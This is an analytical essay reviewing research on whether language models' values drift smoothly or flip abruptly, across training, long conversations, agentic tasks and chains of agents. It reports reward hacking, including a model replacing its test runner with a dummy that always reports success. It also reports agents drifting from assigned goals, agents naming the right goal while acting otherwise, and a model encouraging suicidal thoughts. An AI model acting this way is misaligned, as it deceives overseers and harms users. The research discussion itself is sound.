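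The rise in neutrality was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps, but a smooth change could be that fast. Suppose a model covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its final level of neutrality at every step, as a hot drink does when it cools to room temperature. If it covers 63% of the distance in the first 3% of training, it will have covered 95% after 9%, without crossing any threshold. Bhatia and colleagues saved the models trained on WildChat only every 500 steps, so their measurements couldn't easily distinguish this from a jump.

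Preference optimisation changed the models' stances much less. In two popular data sets, the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style and length and rarely in values, so the models could learn little about values from comparing them. Bhatia and colleagues describe this drift as minimal or absent, which is slightly too strong. On climate change, for example, two of the three methods they tested raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.20 and 0.27.

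Researchers compared the training methods DPO, SimPO and PPO using the same pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards them.

The training methods offer a simpler explanation than two basins for why the model went further in the direction it already leaned. PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its state at the start of the stage, and DPO also compares the model with that starting version. The penalty pulls the model back toward where it started, and most arguments about stable goals fail to establish a pull of this kind. Bhatia and colleagues found that the model's values moved further when they weakened the penalty. But the pull comes from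 the training method, so it disappears if a later developer trains the model without the penalty.

### Learning to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Sometimes a model gets the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that exits with the signal for success before any tests have run.

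Reward hacking can stay rare for a while and then become common very quickly, because training can strengthen a trick only when the model tries it. Suppose that each training step raises the rate of hacking in proportion to the product of how often the model hacks and how often it doesn't. The log-odds of hacking then rise by the same amount at every step. If that amount is 0.1, the rate takes 40 steps to go from 0.25% to 12%, another 20 to reach 50%, and 20 more to reach 88%. Constant hacking is the only stable state here, and the model moves towards it from the beginning, so the rapid rise isn't a jump from one stable state to another.

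Learning to cheat bears on a model's values if it also makes the model behave worse in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that this happened in models at the AI company Anthropic. According to a description of that work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that learned to cheat on Anthropic's own coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

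Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four open models, using programming problems with three known loopholes. They told some models about the loopholes in their instructions and asked them not to use them. They first trained other models on about 70,000 artificial documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes.

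Most of the models learned to hack, but they did not consistently become broadly misaligned. In the worst runs with instructions, the misalignment rate averaged between 4% and 6.4% across six tests. The smallest model, Olmo 7B, had higher average rates after training on the documents, at 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs with different seeds. Most of this misalignment came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in the other. The larger Olmo model did so in 25% and 15% of cases.

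Two runs are far too few to show that chance can send identical models to different outcomes, even with a gap like the one between 65% and 39%. In the smallest model, comparison runs in which hacking was impossible also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so hacking can't be responsible for the whole effect. In two of the models, training on the documents had already raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began. Golechha and colleagues mostly tested misalignment at a single point, shortly after hacking had peaked, so their results show little about whether misalignment rose smoothly.

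Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less misalignment. They trained the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b with reinforcement learning alone, on a wider range of coding tasks, and left them to discover the loopholes themselves, which they did many times over. GPT-OSS often wrote that it would cheat before doing so, and it learned to replace the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game against a strong computer opponent. But they showed essentially no broader misalignment, either in conversation or in the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used.

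Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples, so the difference must come at least partly from the training. Documents about reward hacking may teach a model to associate it with a malicious character, so that learning to cheat also brings out that character's other traits. Or a model that faces many different loopholes may learn a set of separate tricks rather than a general attitude. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

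They even tried to provoke broader misalignment by telling the models partway through training that hacking was evil and forbidden, while continuing to reward it. Hacking dipped and then recovered, but broader misalignment still did not appear. The recovery suggests that the rewards led the models back to hacking. It isn't evidence that cheating and other bad behaviour reinforce each other strongly enough for one to bring on the rest.

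Abrupt changes did occur in some of these experiments. Golechha and colleagues saw runs in which a model learned to hack, lost almost all its reward, and later learned to hack again more reliably. They cannot explain this pattern but suspect it may come from a fault in the training process. A sudden change in behaviour during reinforcement learning is therefore not by itself a sign that a model's values have flipped.

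### Tests for a true flip

The equation for slow shifts and sudden flips predicts two effects that we would not expect from a steep but smooth change. Near the threshold, identical models should end up in two separate groups, with almost none in between. The change should also show hysteresis, meaning that undoing it requires going back past the point where it first happened.

An experimenter could look for two groups by training many copies of a model on the same data with different random seeds. Five copies are too few, because if one run in ten flips, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will. With twenty copies, that chance falls to 12%. The experimenter also has to wait until the models have stopped changing, because a fast but smooth change can look like two groups while it is under way.

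To test for hysteresis, a natural quantity to vary is the share of bad examples in the training data. Betley and colleagues report that in experiments by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples. This threshold could reflect a sudden flip, or a smooth increase in misalignment that was too small to notice below 75%.

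A convenient way to tell a flip from a smooth curve is to start from both ends. Take one aligned model and one that earlier training has made misaligned, and train both on the same mixture, say 60% bad examples. If both settle at 20% misaligned answers, the mixture determines the outcome and there is only one attractor. If one settles at 5% and the other at 40%, there may be two. (Training a misaligned model on purely good examples, which can undo much of the damage, doesn't answer the question, because hysteresis concerns the mixtures in between.)

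Several things could be mistaken for hysteresis. Most training schedules shrink the steps almost to nothing by the end, so two models could stay apart only because they had stopped changing. A penalty that ties each model to its starting point would also keep them apart. The experiment therefore needs steps of constant size and no such penalty, and the gap should remain when training runs twice as long.

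With eleven mixtures from 0% to 100%, two starting models and twenty seeds, this would take 440 training runs. That is a lot for a model with 32 billion parameters, but Betley and colleagues note that emergent misalignment also occurs in models with only half a billion. A university laboratory could easily do a few hundred short runs on models of that size.

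## Can a model's values shift during a conversation or a long task, without any training?

A language model can express different values at the end of a conversation or a long task than at the beginning, even though its parameters stay the same. In most experiments, the expressed values shifted slowly with the subject of the conversation, or the model copied what was already in its context. Some experiments found abrupt changes, but only one comes close to showing that a model has two stable ways of behaving under the same pressure.

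### The conversation as a state

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before people use it. The model then produces each answer from its context, which consists of the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers. Each new answer joins the context and influences the next one, so the model applies a fixed rule (its parameters) to a growing state (its context).

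This feedback can be weak or strong. Suppose an assistant has to follow a rule, and s is the share of its earlier answers that broke it. Let the log-odds that its next answer breaks the rule be −3 + b·s, where b is how strongly the assistant tends to repeat itself. With b = 2, the share settles at about 5%, wherever it starts. With b = 6, it settles at about 7% if it starts below 50% and about 93% if it starts above. The second case is equivalent to the equation for Alice's attitude to Trump, because the assistant's answers reinforce one another as her judgements do. If a user pastes in a history of mostly rule-breaking answers, the assistant with b = 2 gradually returns to following the rule, while the one with b = 6 keeps breaking it.

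A model's behavior can shift during a conversation without any change in what the model has learned. When the user opens a new conversation, the history is gone and the model behaves as it did before the shift. Its parameters could produce both the earlier and the later kinds of answer all along, and the context determined which kind it gave.

A value is a lasting disposition that shows in many situations, so a change that disappears when the conversation ends is better described as a change of persona, the character the model plays. This distinction matters less for an agent that works on one task for weeks, or that saves notes and rereads them later. Its context is most of what it carries from one decision to the next, and those decisions affect people in the same way whether or not a fresh copy would have decided differently.

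### Subjects that move the persona

To follow such changes, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on a few conspicuous sentences. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built one from the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. It answered 240 questions under each of five versions of a role's instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model picked out the answers that stayed in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over these, which made each role a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

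The direction in which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters were towards one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants were towards the other. The default persona, the helpful assistant that developers train a model to play, was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activations of this default persona and those of the role-playing answers. When they pushed the activations away from the assistant's end, the models more often gave themselves new names or human life histories, and a strong push made two of them write mystical, theatrical prose. This shows that the axis causally affects behaviour.

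They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 each on coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The models stayed close to the default persona while they helped with code and writing, but all three moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever of the three simulated users they talked to. Models stayed near the default persona when users asked for checklists or technical explanations, and moved away when users told them about something painful or pressed them to describe their own inner experience.

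Coding is plausibly the stable subject because a question about a failing test is much the same in the tenth turn as in the first, and any competent consultant would answer it the same way. Someone who is grieving may want a friend more than a consultant, and the training text contains many friends, mystics and confidants for the model to imitate.

Lu and colleagues also asked whether a model's position depended more on the latest message or on its previous position. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the position of the next answer, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. They concluded that the latest message matters most. If so, the models resemble the weakly committed agent in the equation for slow shifts and sudden flips, whose position follows the pressure and returns when the pressure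 stops.

That conclusion is probably right, but the regression doesn't quite establish it. Messages late in a conversation about grief resemble one another, so a message also indicates what kind of conversation it came from and roughly how far in. A model that accumulated every small push could therefore produce similar figures. A more direct test would be to ask the same coding question after fifteen turns of philosophy and in a fresh conversation, then compare the positions of the two answers. Any difference would be due to the history alone.

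Moving away from the default persona isn't necessarily a change for the worse. In a further experiment, the models first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. Models very rarely complied when the first answer lay near the assistant's end. They complied more often the further it lay from that end, but the correlation was moderate (between 0.39 and 0.52). Angels and demons lie about equally far from the assistant, but only the demons complied much with harmful requests. In one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while it talked to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged thoughts of suicide. Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by keeping the model's activations within their usual range.

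Less charged conversations seem to move models much less. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which tested ways to keep a model in an assigned character, left out default and mildly drawn personas because earlier work had found little drift in them. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, the simulated people played by GPT-4o drifted least. Those meant to be balanced between survival and self-expression, one of the study's two value dimensions, often ended up closer to survival. The shared direction suggests that the shift came from the model's own habits rather than random variation, although some of the gap may have existed from the first conversation.

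### Agents that copy themselves

On a long task, a shift has more time to build up, and an agent's own actions make up much of its context. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it. The drift score was the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its original goal without this pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

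When the prompt simply stated the goal, every model drifted over the 30 rounds of trading. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A firmer prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift for both goals, so some of the drift came from the weak wording of the first prompt. The messages also worked better when they appealed to the models' training, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pensioners.

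A second experiment tested for early signs of intrinsification, in which a means becomes an end. The agents had to make profits for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then notice that the step was complete and return to the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profits and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of context. GPT-4o mini was already drifting substantially after 16 rounds. Across the models, agents drifted more through inaction than through action, as they bought the right shares more readily than they sold the wrong ones.

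Arike and colleagues altered the first phase to test whether the agents had come to want profit for its own sake or were drifting for another reason. In one version, they replaced it with a single repeated token, which left the original instructions just as far back in the text. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced all of the agent's answers and actions with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such examples, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again. Since random strings express no wish for profit, the agents seem to have been continuing whatever pattern came before, which is a much simpler process than acquiring a new goal. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call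 the evidence only suggestive.

### Taking over another agent's drift

Newer models' goals are much harder to shift through pressure alone. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The goal was profit, and the prompt was even firmer than before. Over 30 rounds of pressure, the new models showed no drift apart from small fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted as before.

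The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more rounds as if the earlier decisions were their own. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before answering resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the original goal.

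This comes close to testing for two attractors by starting from both ends. Qwen3-235B stayed at zero drift under pressure when it had a clean history, but moved further from its goal under the same kind of pressure when it was given GPT-4o-mini's history. A model with a single attractor should have moved back toward the goal, however slowly. The rule-breaking assistant with b = 6 behaves like Qwen3-235B here, approaching one of two resting points depending on its history.

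The evidence is still limited. All the runs continued a single record from GPT-4o-mini, results varied widely between runs, and ten rounds are too few to show where a model would have settled. The new agent also inherited a portfolio full of the wrong shares. In the version with a temporary goal, most models named the right goal after taking over and spent new money accordingly, but didn't sell the shares they already held. This looks more like a failure to finish the task than a change of goal. When the prompt made explicit that the budget included existing shares, GPT-5-mini's adherence became perfect, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. Preliminary runs in a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

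In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. After the change, the models almost always pursued only one of the two goals. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched.

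A split into two groups with almost nothing in between is one of the signs of a flip, but it has a simpler explanation here, since agents that pick one of two contradictory instructions and obey it would produce the same split. A general respect for system prompts doesn't explain which agents switched. Qwen3-235B sided with the system prompt more often than the Gemini models did when a user's message directly contradicted it, yet it was more easily misled by an inherited history.

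### Rules that give way

The pressure on an agent can also come from values it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 worked through 12 programming tasks in random order, with ten runs per condition. The models had a file of instructions, for example to save time by skipping a security check, and read code comments, supposedly from colleagues or auditors, in favour of the check. In every run, GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but broke it by the ninth task. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini hardly drifted.

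The average rose over several tasks, but, as with the second village, each agent may have switched abruptly at a different time. The direction of the drift is more informative. If the growing context had only made the agents forgetful, they should have broken both kinds of instruction. Instead, the comments seem to have strengthened a preference that GPT-5 mini already had. In some conditions without any comments, instructions that favoured convenience also failed more often over time. A second scoring method, which counted only deliberate violations, did not confirm those failures, so they may have been ordinary mistakes.

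### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift in conversations settles at a steady level. If small errors kept adding up instead, a long conversation would behave like a random walk and could end up anywhere. They compared models with a reference model, GPT-4.1, using KL divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the next piece of text and is zero when those probabilities are identical.

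In one task, models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user asked for something more conversational at each turn. Over eight turns the divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. To describe this, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

Here D is the divergence. If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. For Llama-3.1-70B they found a = 15.5 and b = −1.05, which gives a resting level of 14.8. They interpret the negative slope b as a restoring force.

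This interpretation is doubtful because pure noise would produce the same pattern. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random number with a fixed average, a very high number would usually be followed by a lower one, because most numbers are lower. The slope would then average −1, and the line would explain half of the variance in the changes. For both GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the slope was close to −1 and the line explained 49% of the variance. Eight turns also give only seven changes, and with so few, even a random walk would usually produce a clearly negative slope.

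One of the fits also contradicts the idea of a stable level. In the equation, each turn multiplies the distance from the resting level by 1 + b. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders of the original instructions, b was −2.44, so each turn would move the model to the other side of the resting level, 1.44 times as far away. The estimates support the more modest conclusion that drift over a few turns doesn't necessarily grow.

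The reminders helped in a more realistic task, where models played customers with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard. Two reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the answers by 16% to 27%. In the rewriting task their effects were mixed, and the estimated resting level of Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly. These results concern instructions about style and errands. Dongre and colleagues distinguish such "context drift" from a departure from intended values, so the results apply to values only by analogy.

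### Two copies in conversation

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the company's report on its tests of the model) describes the best-known candidate for an attractor in conversation. When two copies of Claude talked to each other without a set task, they usually turned to philosophical questions about consciousness, then to mutual gratitude and spiritual themes. Many of the conversations ended in emoji or near-empty messages.

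Lu and colleagues' findings suggest why this would happen more readily between two copies than with a person. If a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, a human user keeps influencing it from outside, and a practical question brings it back to its usual manner. Between two copies, the latest message always comes from another instance of the same model. If each copy answers warmth with slightly more warmth, nothing in the conversation counteracts the increase, and it continues until the messages can hardly become any warmer. Lu and colleagues also produced a strikingly similar mystical style by pushing Llama and Gemma away from the assistant's end, though with different models and a different procedure.

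Ending on the same themes isn't enough to establish an attractor, since all the conversations started from the same model with similar openings. An experimenter could interrupt two copies at turn 20 with a question about tax law, remove the interruption a few turns later, and see whether they return to spiritual themes. Repeating this at different turns could also help estimate where the basin begins. It would be just as important to test whether the copies' choices change. Two models that exchange blessings may still refuse the same harmful requests as before, in which case only their style has changed, not their values.

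### Abrupt changes as examples accumulate

Adding examples to a model's context can change its answers abruptly, and for one kind of example researchers can predict when this will happen. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 questions with the answers a particular persona would give, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would.

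One account treats the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it should answer as a given persona or that it shouldn't. The log-odds of the first hypothesis equal a starting value plus the evidence from the examples in the prompt. The starting value is low for a persona such as a psychopath. The evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. Steering, or adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, changes the starting value.

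Suppose the log-odds start at −6 and the evidence equals the square root of N. The table shows the resulting probability of an answer in character, with and without steering that raises the starting log-odds by 2.

| Examples, N | Log-odds | Answers in character | The same with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
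| 100 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

The numbers are invented, but the real curves had the same S-shape. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at others. The correlation between prediction and measurement averaged 0.98, which is unusually good for research on abrupt change in language models. Prediction was easier because the questions allowed only two answers and the experimenters controlled every example.

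The log-odds rise smoothly, so the result isn't a sudden flip between stable states. On this Bayesian account, taking examples away would bring the old answers back by the same path. Hysteresis could arise if the model wrote the examples itself. Each answer in character would then count as evidence for the next, and the process could continue after the original examples had become a small part of the context. Menon and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation, because their agents added their own decisions to the history they had inherited.

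### A formula for the moment of change

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) derive a condition for when a model will switch from desirable to undesirable answers, and present it as a possible warning signal for any ChatGPT-like model. The condition uses three vectors, each an average of activations: C for the conversation so far, B for desirable answers and D for undesirable ones. They obtain B and D from six sample phrases each, such as "The Earth is round" for B and "The Earth is flat" for D.

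The order parameter is x = C·(D − B), where the dot stands for a product that is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. If x is positive, the model gives an undesirable answer at once. If x is negative, it starts with a desirable one, and what follows depends on whether B overlaps more with itself or with D. If it overlaps more with itself, desirable answers are an attractor and the model stays there. Otherwise every desirable sentence brings the conversation nearer to undesirable ones, and the switch comes after about

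n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] · exp(B·(C − B))

sentences or phrases. If the first bracket is −2, the second −0.5 and the exponent 0, the model produces about four good sentences before it turns.

Johnson and Huo tested this on seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, using three loaded questions, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. The formula correctly predicted whether the undesirable answer came immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases. They compare this with the 50% expected from a coin toss, but always guessing the more common outcome might also beat 50%, and 21 cases based on three questions are far from independent. The models are also old and small, and their developers never trained them as assistants. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether n* gives the right moment in a long conversation with a current chatbot.

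Johnson and Huo studied real conversations using 207,443 answers from a Stanford collection of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. An answer was more likely to be undesirable when a larger share of the earlier conversation was undesirable. The odds were 4.7 times as high when all the earlier content was undesirable as when none of it was. They were also 2.7 times as high when the user's message just before the answer was undesirable. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the common idea that models get worse simply because a conversation is long.

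They argue that only an account like theirs predicts this combination. That seems too strong. Some conversations are about darker subjects throughout, and the average of many earlier messages reflects such lasting features better than the latest message alone. The average would therefore predict better even if the model's answers had no effect on one another. The analysis also used labels for the content of messages, not the vectors in the formula. Undesirable answers did cluster in time, but the correlation between neighbouring answers was only 0.09, against −0.07 after shuffling. It would probably have been much higher if most conversations had flipped into a lasting bad state.

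A student's small exploratory experiment, with 26 dialogues on Llama-3.1-70B, found changes that looked like flips. In 14 dialogues the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't", and in the other 12 a user tried to talk it out of its safety rules. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of these the break was sharp, most often near turn 10. With so few dialogues and only one model, the result justifies a larger study but little more. A rule against contractions also makes any failure look sudden, because the first "don't" breaks it completely. The model can then copy that contraction from its context, so a small accident could start a lasting change. The experimenter could test this by deleting the first contraction and continuing the conversation.

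### When words and actions disagree

Any of these studies could mistake a change in what a model says about its goals for a change in what it does. Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end of each run which goal they were following. The models that drifted more also named the wrong goal more often, so their statements matched their actions fairly well. Statements and actions often disagreed in the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested. Several agents named the right goal but still kept the wrong shares, so a monitor that relied on their statements would have missed the drift.

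The scoring method can also hide drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares a model's later behaviour with its behaviour at the start of the same conversation. This is a sensible measure of change, but a model that misread its character at the start would score well for repeating the mistake. The study also used the same set of models to play the characters and to judge them, which could make their agreement look better than it is.

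Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and support, are a natural place to look for slow shifts, because the same person may talk to one for months. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long real-world conversations, cites *Best friends, not forever*, a July 2026 audit by Venkit and colleagues that evaluates persona collapse and behavioural drift in companions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companions respond to vulnerable users, tracked conversations with GPT-4.1 over four weeks. The share of answers that pushed back against the user ("corrective friction") rose steadily from 2.9% to 6.0%, while probing became less common.

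The companion pushed back more over the four weeks, though many people would have expected it to become more agreeable as it got to know someone. Changes in the kinds of situation that users brought up explained almost none of the drift in probing, although users may have confided more deeply within each kind. The same rise in pushback appeared when a second model relabelled all the conversations. Researchers can't tell from the logs alone whether the growing history of each conversation caused the rise or whether something else changed during those weeks. They could test this by giving the same model a message from the fourth week twice, once with the user's full history and once without it.

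## What happens to goals that are passed on between agents?

When agents pass their goals on to other agents, the group's values can change a great deal even if no single agent changes. The copies may be inaccurate, some goals may spread faster than others, and newcomers may adopt whatever most of the group already does. Experiments with language models have found both inaccurate copying and conformity, including abrupt flips of a whole group. Most of these experiments measured things much simpler than values, such as the choice of a letter. The argument that competition will select for selfish AI systems is still mainly theoretical.

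A law firm can become more aggressive even if none of its lawyers ever changes her mind about how to practise law. Suppose one partner in five is aggressive, the rest are careful, and juniors learn their manner from the partner who trains them. If an aggressive partner trains three juniors for every two that a careful partner trains, selection will make about 65% of the firm aggressive after five generations. Juniors may also misremember what they learned (a loss of fidelity) or behave like most people in their office (conformity). One could tell these apart by counting how many juniors each kind of partner trains, comparing juniors with their own trainers, and watching juniors who move to an office with a different majority.

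A developer can copy a finished model's parameters exactly, so copying alone doesn't change its goals. Goals are more likely to change when one system writes instructions for another, when a model learns from another model's output, or when an agent takes over the record of another agent's work and inherits that agent's drift from its original goals.

### How much can copying preserve?

When a message is copied repeatedly, a slight increase in the error rate can eventually cause the message to be lost altogether. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen described the limit above which this happens, the error threshold, for molecules that copy themselves.

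Suppose the original version of a message makes σ copies in the time in which any altered version makes one. The message has N items, and the copier gets each item right with probability q, so a whole copy is perfect with probability q^N. The original survives as long as its perfect copies outnumber the copies of its average competitor, which means that

σ·q^N > 1, or N < ln σ / (−ln q)

With a twofold advantage (σ = 2) and a 1% chance of miscopying each item (q = 0.99), the limit is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 items. If errors never restore the original message, its long-run share of the population is (σ·q^N − 1)/(σ − 1). The table gives this share for a message of 69 items.

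| Chance of miscopying an item | Perfect copies | Long-run share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 87% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 71% | 42% |
| 0.8% | 57% | 15% |
| 0.9% | 54% | 7% |
| 1.0% | just under 50% | 0 |
| 1.1% | 47% | 0 |

The original's share of the population falls smoothly to zero, but the rest of the population changes abruptly. Below the threshold, the original keeps producing new altered versions, most of which still resemble it. Above the threshold, nothing replaces these close copies, and their errors pile up. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* describes how the population then wanders through all possible sequences, and how its average distance from the original changes abruptly. If the last original has gone, better copying won't help, so the loss can be permanent even without the two attractors that cause hysteresis.

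The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The derivation in *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* assumes a single best sequence and ignores errors that restore it. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, points out that most research on the threshold considers only this case, although whether the threshold exists and where it lies depend on how well the other sequences do. He also calls it unrealistic to assume that no error is ever fatal. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* argues, as its title indicates, that fatal errors don't rule out a threshold. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* reports that the threshold is less sharp for short sequences.

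Harmless errors raise the limit. To account for the share λ of single changes that don't affect how well the molecule works, *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* replaces q in the formula with q + (1 − q)·λ. If λ is one half, the limit in the example rises from 69 items to about 138. The molecule then keeps its function but not its exact sequence, and function is also what anyone would want to preserve in a goal.

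For goals, the threshold is only an analogy. A goal isn't a string of separate items that fail independently, and nobody has measured σ or q for one. An AI system can also check its instructions against a stored original, which Eigen's molecules could not do. The analogy works best for a long list of instructions that many agents rewrite for one another, if the agents with accurate versions get more of the work. Without that advantage, there is no threshold and items are lost steadily. If a single line of agents passes on the 69 items with a 1% error rate per item at each handover, about 42 will still be intact after fifty handovers.

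### Texts that change as models retell them

Language models make systematic errors when they retell something. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 copies of the same model. Each copy had to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three tasks and 20 initial texts. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were, so their results are about writing and not values.

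To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final = a + s·initial

The attractor is the score that the line leaves unchanged, a/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − |s|. If a = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the attractor is at 0.5, and a text with an initial score of 0 reaches 0.3 after one chain and 0.42 after a second. When the strength is near 1, the final score hardly depends on the initial one.

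Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was strongest for toxicity, which soon fell close to zero, and increased when the task left the model more freedom. The result of a single step often predicted the rest of the chain poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after the first step, but Llama-3-8B's were much less toxic after nine steps.

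This method uses a straight line, which can leave only one score unchanged, so it could not have found two attractors. Yet the final positivity scores for both Llama 3 models had two peaks. There may be two attractors, or texts that started out different may have kept some of their original tone. Running many chains from one fairly neutral text would help distinguish these explanations, because if there were two attractors, chains from that text could end at either peak.

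Every text in these chains had exactly one successor, so there was no selection, and all the change came from how the models tend to write. A goal passed along a similar chain would probably move towards what the models tend to write about such goals. The error threshold assumes undirected errors, so it would be a poor guide to the result.

### A society that differs from its design

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* measured something closer to values, in a simulated society of 1,238 people from many cultures. Each person had a position on two scales from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. One scale runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Pairs of these simulated people discussed subjects such as retirement or water limits for farmers, and another model then judged each person's position from the conversations.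 The study therefore measured values by what the simulated people said rather than by a pattern in their choices.

Although few of these people drifted (1.9% with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B on the strict scoring), the society's final mix of values was very different from the assigned one. People with traditional and survival values made up 10.3% of the assigned population, but 18.4% of the final one with GPT-4o and 39.2% with Gemma. The share of people who were moderate on both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0% with GPT-4o and 6.6% with Gemma.

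Drift can't explain most of this. If 6.4% of Gemma's people changed position, they could account for at most 6.4 points of a 29-point rise. The larger cause was that many people never expressed their assigned values. On the strict scoring, only 44.2% of GPT-4o's people and 32.1% of Gemma's expressed them in their first two conversations. Many of these errors went in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out in the totals.

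The study may understate later drift, because each person's full history averages only about six conversations and includes the first two. Faithfulness also depended on the description. In a smaller test with 82 people, the experimenters removed details such as age, religion and occupation and left only the assigned values. GPT-4o then expressed those values in 71% of cases. The fuller descriptions had apparently given the model more stereotypes to follow.

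### How a committed minority can flip a group

Unlike poor copying, conformity has a result that depends on what the majority does, and it can produce a true flip. The best demonstration with people is *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of members saw a picture of a face and each chose a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own and their partners' choices, yet every group soon agreed on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name.

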